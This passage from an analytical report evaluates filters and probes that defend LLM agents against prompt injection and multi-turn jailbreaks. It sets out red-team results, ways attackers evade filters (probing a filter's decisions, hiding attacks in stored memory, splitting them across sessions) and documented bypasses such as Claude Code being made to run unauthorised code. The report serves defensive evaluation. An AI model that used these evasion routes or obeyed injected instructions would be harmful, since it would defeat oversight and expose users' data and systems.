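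Every user also has to wait for the rewriting. Each attempt takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and normal conversations need 1.5 attempts on average, which adds about four seconds to a 500-token reply. The rewritten replies followed instructions almost as well as the originals, but their score on a general conversation benchmark fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. An LLM judge also assigned those scores, so D-Judge may have skewed them.

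The published tests of Defensive M2S, G-Guard, the gradient detector, Conf-Guard and the small encoders didn't include attacks designed to evade the filter being tested, though some of the attacks adapted to the model's replies. An attacker who can watch a conversation-level filter's decisions might learn how much of the earlier conversation it takes into account, as well as which words it tends to flag.

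### What agents add

An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session can build up a high total without any attack. Some filters also slow down as the history grows. Computing the three signals that Mishra and colleagues use took 73 milliseconds per turn in 8-turn conversations and 1.7 seconds per turn in 128-turn conversations. G-Guard limits computation by dropping the parts of the graph that seem least relevant, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove evidence when the harmful aim is spread over many turns.

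Stored memory lets an attack outlast the session it began in. If a filter resets its score at the end of a session but the agent keeps its notes, the agent can retrieve a harmful note the next day, when the filter has no record of why the earlier session looked suspicious. The filter would have to scan the note again when the agent retrieves it, or store a risk label with it. Li and colleagues recommend tracking where text came from even after the agent has summarised or saved it.

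Agents also read text from several sources, such as the user, web pages and emails. A filter that keeps a single total for the session can restrict the user's tools because of something a stranger wrote. Keeping a separate total for each source avoids this, but the filter can then miss an attack whose parts arrive from different sources.

An attacker can also divide a task among several sessions or accounts, so even a perfect reading of one session may reveal nothing. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that links related activity across sessions and user IDs. Over two months, six people who knew how it worked produced more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions and found two ways in which it failed. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the attackers divided a task into consecutive steps, and 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which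 they tried to corrupt the information it relied on.

The filter flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as it built up within one conversation. Memory may therefore be most useful for connecting attempts that would otherwise look unrelated. These results are stronger evidence than a static test provides, though they come from only 29 sessions. An operator would have to keep records on users across sessions, which a simple prompt filter doesn't require.

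There is little other evidence on agents. Li and colleagues found only a few multi-turn attacks that involve tools or persistent files, and their own experiments cover only single conversations.

### A fair test of memory

The most useful experiment would compare one filter with and without memory, on the same attacks, with both versions set to interrupt the same share of harmless conversations. Comparing two different filters can't show whether memory made the difference.

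The harmless conversations have to be as long as the attacks. In CoSafe, an existing collection of conversations, every attack has three user messages and every harmless example has one, so a program could get a perfect score by counting messages, as Mishra and colleagues point out. The harmless conversations should also come from real use, given what happened to the gradient detector's threshold on WildChat, and those for agents should include long sessions with many tool results. The sample must also be large enough to measure a low false positive rate.

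As in tests of other filters, the attackers should include people who know how the defence works. They should also be free to start new sessions and leave text in the agent's memory, since a test confined to one conversation would favour a filter that keeps no record between conversations. An alarm should count as a success only if it comes before the harmful reply or action. For an agent, this means checking whether it had already sent the email or deleted the file, because a later alarm would not undo the action.

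## How much filters add in deployed agents

Developers now train leading models to ignore injected instructions, so a filter only helps against attacks the model would otherwise obey. A filter that stops 80% of those attacks prevents 40% of all attacks from succeeding if the model would obey half of them, but only 0.08% if the model would obey one in 1,000.

Anthropic publishes system cards that describe its tests of new models, including results with and without its safeguards. Most of the figures below come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, two months before Fable 5.2.

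### What the safeguards are

Three kinds of check affect these results, and only the probes are prompt filters in the usual sense:

- **Prompt injection probes** inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction.
- **A tool-call classifier** blocks actions that look dangerous, whatever text led to them.
- **Cybersecurity and biology classifiers** target misuse by users. With Fable 5.1, flagged requests can fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

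Auto mode combines the probes with the tool-call classifier. It replaces requests for the user's approval in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has been the default there since mid-August 2026. The cybersecurity and biology classifiers stayed on in all the tests below, including those "without" safeguards.

### The results with and without safeguards

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan has also developed a stronger version for coding, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario. The safeguards were the probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and all of auto mode in the browser test. All the models used extended thinking.

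| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without | Successful attempts, with | Scenarios broken, without | Scenarios broken, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
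| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
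| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In coding, the probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by about 78% for both attackers. But the stronger attacker still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. Its success rate fell from more than one in two attempts to about one in eight, which makes little difference to an attacker with 200 attempts.

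The benefit also depends on the model. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Sonnet 5, so a filter's result with one model is a poor guide to its result with another. Perhaps the attacks that still work on Sonnet 5 are also the ones the probes tend to miss.

In computer use, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded both with and without the probes, so the probes made no measurable difference. They had almost nothing left to prevent, so this test can't measure how good they are.

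The browser result looks best, with successful attacks against Fable 5.1 falling from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. However, auto mode also checks the agent's actions, so not all of the drop can be attributed to the probes. If the 110 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with attackers breaking up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

### When a misuse filter makes injection easier

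Most of the successful coding attacks in tests of Fable 5.1 were against Opus 4.8, which answered the requests that the cybersecurity classifier flagged. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled directly. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and again accounted for every success. Fable 5.1 handled 2,826 requests directly and followed none of the injections.

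The browser test shows the same pattern. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. About one in six attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 did.

Under the earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 was less resistant in coding than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic attributes the gap almost entirely to these fallbacks. That seems likely, but the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 isn't quite even, because the classifier determined which requests each model received, and the attacks it flagged and sent to Opus 4.8 may have been the more effective ones. Running every attack on Fable 5.1 with fallbacks switched off would settle this.

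Fallbacks don't always do harm. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs that fell back to an older model and in 0.07% of runs that stayed on Fable 5.1. Still, a company that adds a filter for one kind of attack should test whether it weakens the agent against another. A wide safety margin, like the one Anthropic uses for Fable 5.1, also sends more harmless work to the weaker model.

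### What two hundred attempts do

Anthropic published attack success rates by number of attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that in one computer-use test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

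1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.178, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. After 200, the chance of failing every time is 0.822^200, or about one in 10^17, so success would be practically certain. The measured rate of 78.6% is about what the formula gives for only eight attempts.

As with Opus 4.5, then, the attempts were not independent, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If scenario i has its own success rate p_i, the overall rate after k attempts is

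1 − average of (1 − p_i)^k.

Suppose an attack works 35.6% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. A single attempt succeeds 17.8% of the time on average, but an attacker who keeps trying can succeed in at most 50% of scenarios. Repeated attempts also help less when the attacks are similar, because if one version fails, the next probably will too.

The simple formula is more accurate when success rates are low and attempts are few. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5 failed 0.6% of the time after one attempt and 6.5% after 15, while the formula predicts 8.6% after 15. The formula is a reasonable warning that repeated attempts can raise the failure rate, but it is a poor way to predict the rate after hundreds of attempts from the rate after one.

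The Opus 4.6 percentages also match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, the safeguards protected three scenarios through all 200 attempts. That is some benefit, but three scenarios are too few to estimate its size.

In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 without safeguards resisted all 200 attack attempts. Seven months later, Gray Swan's stronger attacker broke the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. The earlier result was probably due in large part to a weaker attacker, so it is not good evidence that coding agents can do without a filter.

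### How much comes from the model itself

Better models have made a bigger difference than filters in some settings. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attack attempts in computer use succeeded against that model 0.43% of the time, about a fortieth of the 17.8% rate for Opus 4.6. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 reduced its attack success rate over 200 attempts by only about a quarter. Pogorelec (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller budget model from October, is also much better than its predecessor at ignoring hidden commands (*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*).

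Filters cost more per prevented attack when the agents already resist most attacks. In the earlier example, a company's agents read 100 attacks a day and would obey a fifth of them. With rare and cheap false alarms, the filter cost about $6 per prevented attack. If the agents would instead obey one in a thousand, which is Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, the filter prevents one attack every ten or eleven days, at a cost of about $1,260 each. That may still be worth paying to protect customer records, but the filter is no longer an obvious bargain. The calculation also favors the filter by assuming that it catches the attacks the model would obey as reliably as it catches the rest.

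Comparisons with other developers are rough. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time after 15 attempts. They succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests the other developers' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards, so the scores don't measure how much a filter adds to a Google or OpenAI model.

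OpenAI's recent work on prompt attacks has concentrated on training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that finds weaknesses so that the company can fix them before releasing a model more widely. OpenAI believes its latest models score too well on common robustness tests for those tests to reveal further improvement. Adding a filter would barely change the scores on such tests, even if it helped against newer attacks.

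A developer's summary of its own results also needs checking. Researchers at CAISS, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, said the Fable 5 system card understated regressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) summarises Fable 5's agentic safety as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On prompt injection, the comparison with Opus 4.8 looks fair or even understated. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, gives attack success rates in coding of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

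The comparison with Mythos Preview gives the critics more support. Attackers succeeded in 2.50% of computer-use attempts on Fable 5 in the September card, compared with 0.43% for Mythos Preview in its own card. This suggests a regression but doesn't establish one, because the Fable 5 figure includes fallbacks and the attacker may have changed between the tests.

Fable 5's coding figure shows how unstable such numbers are. It rose from 0.41% in June to 9.70% in September, when Anthropic included fallbacks and Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the responses. Other parts of the test must also have changed, since Opus 4.8 itself had scored only 2.09% in June.

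### Why these figures differ from academic ones

The 12.8% for Fable 5.1 with probes is not directly comparable to the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured against PIGuard, because the first is a share of attempts and the second is a share of scenarios broken after as many as 800 queries. The closest equivalent for Fable 5.1 is 36 of 40 scenarios (90%) after 200 attempts.

That doesn't make PIGuard the better filter, because the attackers differed too. Nasr and colleagues' search program could use the filter's score to revise its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on the coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models, so it had probably not adapted to the probes. An attacker who could practise against the probes would presumably get more attacks past them.

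Other features of the test favour the attacker. Shade had practised on the same scenarios that Gray Swan later used to test it, while a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up. Anthropic calls the threat model for the stronger attacker highly permissive and treats the result as a stress test. Nobody has measured whether these biases outweigh the ones that favour the defender.

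Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time and Fable 5 failed 2.8% of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark more than doubled the same models' failure rates, to 4.8% and 6.5% in the September card.

### Failures in products people use

In June 2026, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). OpenAI, which makes Atlas, had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

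In August, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi made Claude Code run unauthorised code while it was using Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample. Anthropic's Boris Cherny had recently posted that training, probes and an action classifier together could reduce the success of unseen injections to approximately zero. The evidence came from a company Anthropic had hired, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found no successful attacks.

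Both results can be correct, because the commissioned test measured an average over a set of attacks, while wunderwuzzi looked for a single attack that would work. wunderwuzzi advises people to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it, rather than rely on auto mode.

The jailbreak that led Anthropic to train a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 also prompted US export controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique Anthropic already knew about.

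Some reported failures are not real. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

### How common and skilled real attackers are

Security researchers found these flaws, so the cases show what skilled people can do to a target they choose, but not how many criminals try or how skilled they are. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, has a benchmark called *FrontierBreach* that comes closer to actual crime because it generates its attacks from real attack chains the company has discovered. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often real attacks occur.

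Anthropic expects real attackers to be weaker than its test attackers, partly because each new attempt risks detection. That argument applies less well to someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, an example Anthropic uses to explain the danger, because this attacker needs only one attempt per target. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A filter that stopped 78% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would reduce that chance to about 20%, unless it missed that particular email every time.

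Anthropic also reviewed recent usage of its models and found no evidence that anyone had got around its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is mildly reassuring about jailbreaks, but it is little evidence about injections, where the harm may be a leaked file or an unauthorised payment. A review can also miss attacks that its methods don't detect. The share of texts that contain a real attack and the number of attacks a filter prevents are therefore still mostly guesses.

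### What would settle the size of the benefit

To measure what each safeguard adds, testers could run the same model with no injection safeguards, with the probes alone, with the tool-call classifier alone, and with both, training a new attacker against each version. They would switch fallbacks off in one set of runs so that those results come from a single model. They would also measure how much harmless work each version interrupts, which Anthropic's injection results don't include.

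Measuring how much a filter helps against real attackers requires data from real use. A company could set its filter to record suspicious texts without blocking them, then replay the injections it finds in an isolated copy of the agent to see which ones the model follows. It would also have to search a random sample of unflagged texts for injections the filter missed.

Measuring how much filters add in deployed agents would require a very large sample. If one text in 10,000 contains an attack and one attack in 1,000 succeeds against the model, only one text in ten million leads to a successful attack. Observing 20 successful attacks would take about 200 million texts. A single company with a few agents would need years to collect that many, so the large model providers, or many companies pooling their records, would probably have to do the measurement.
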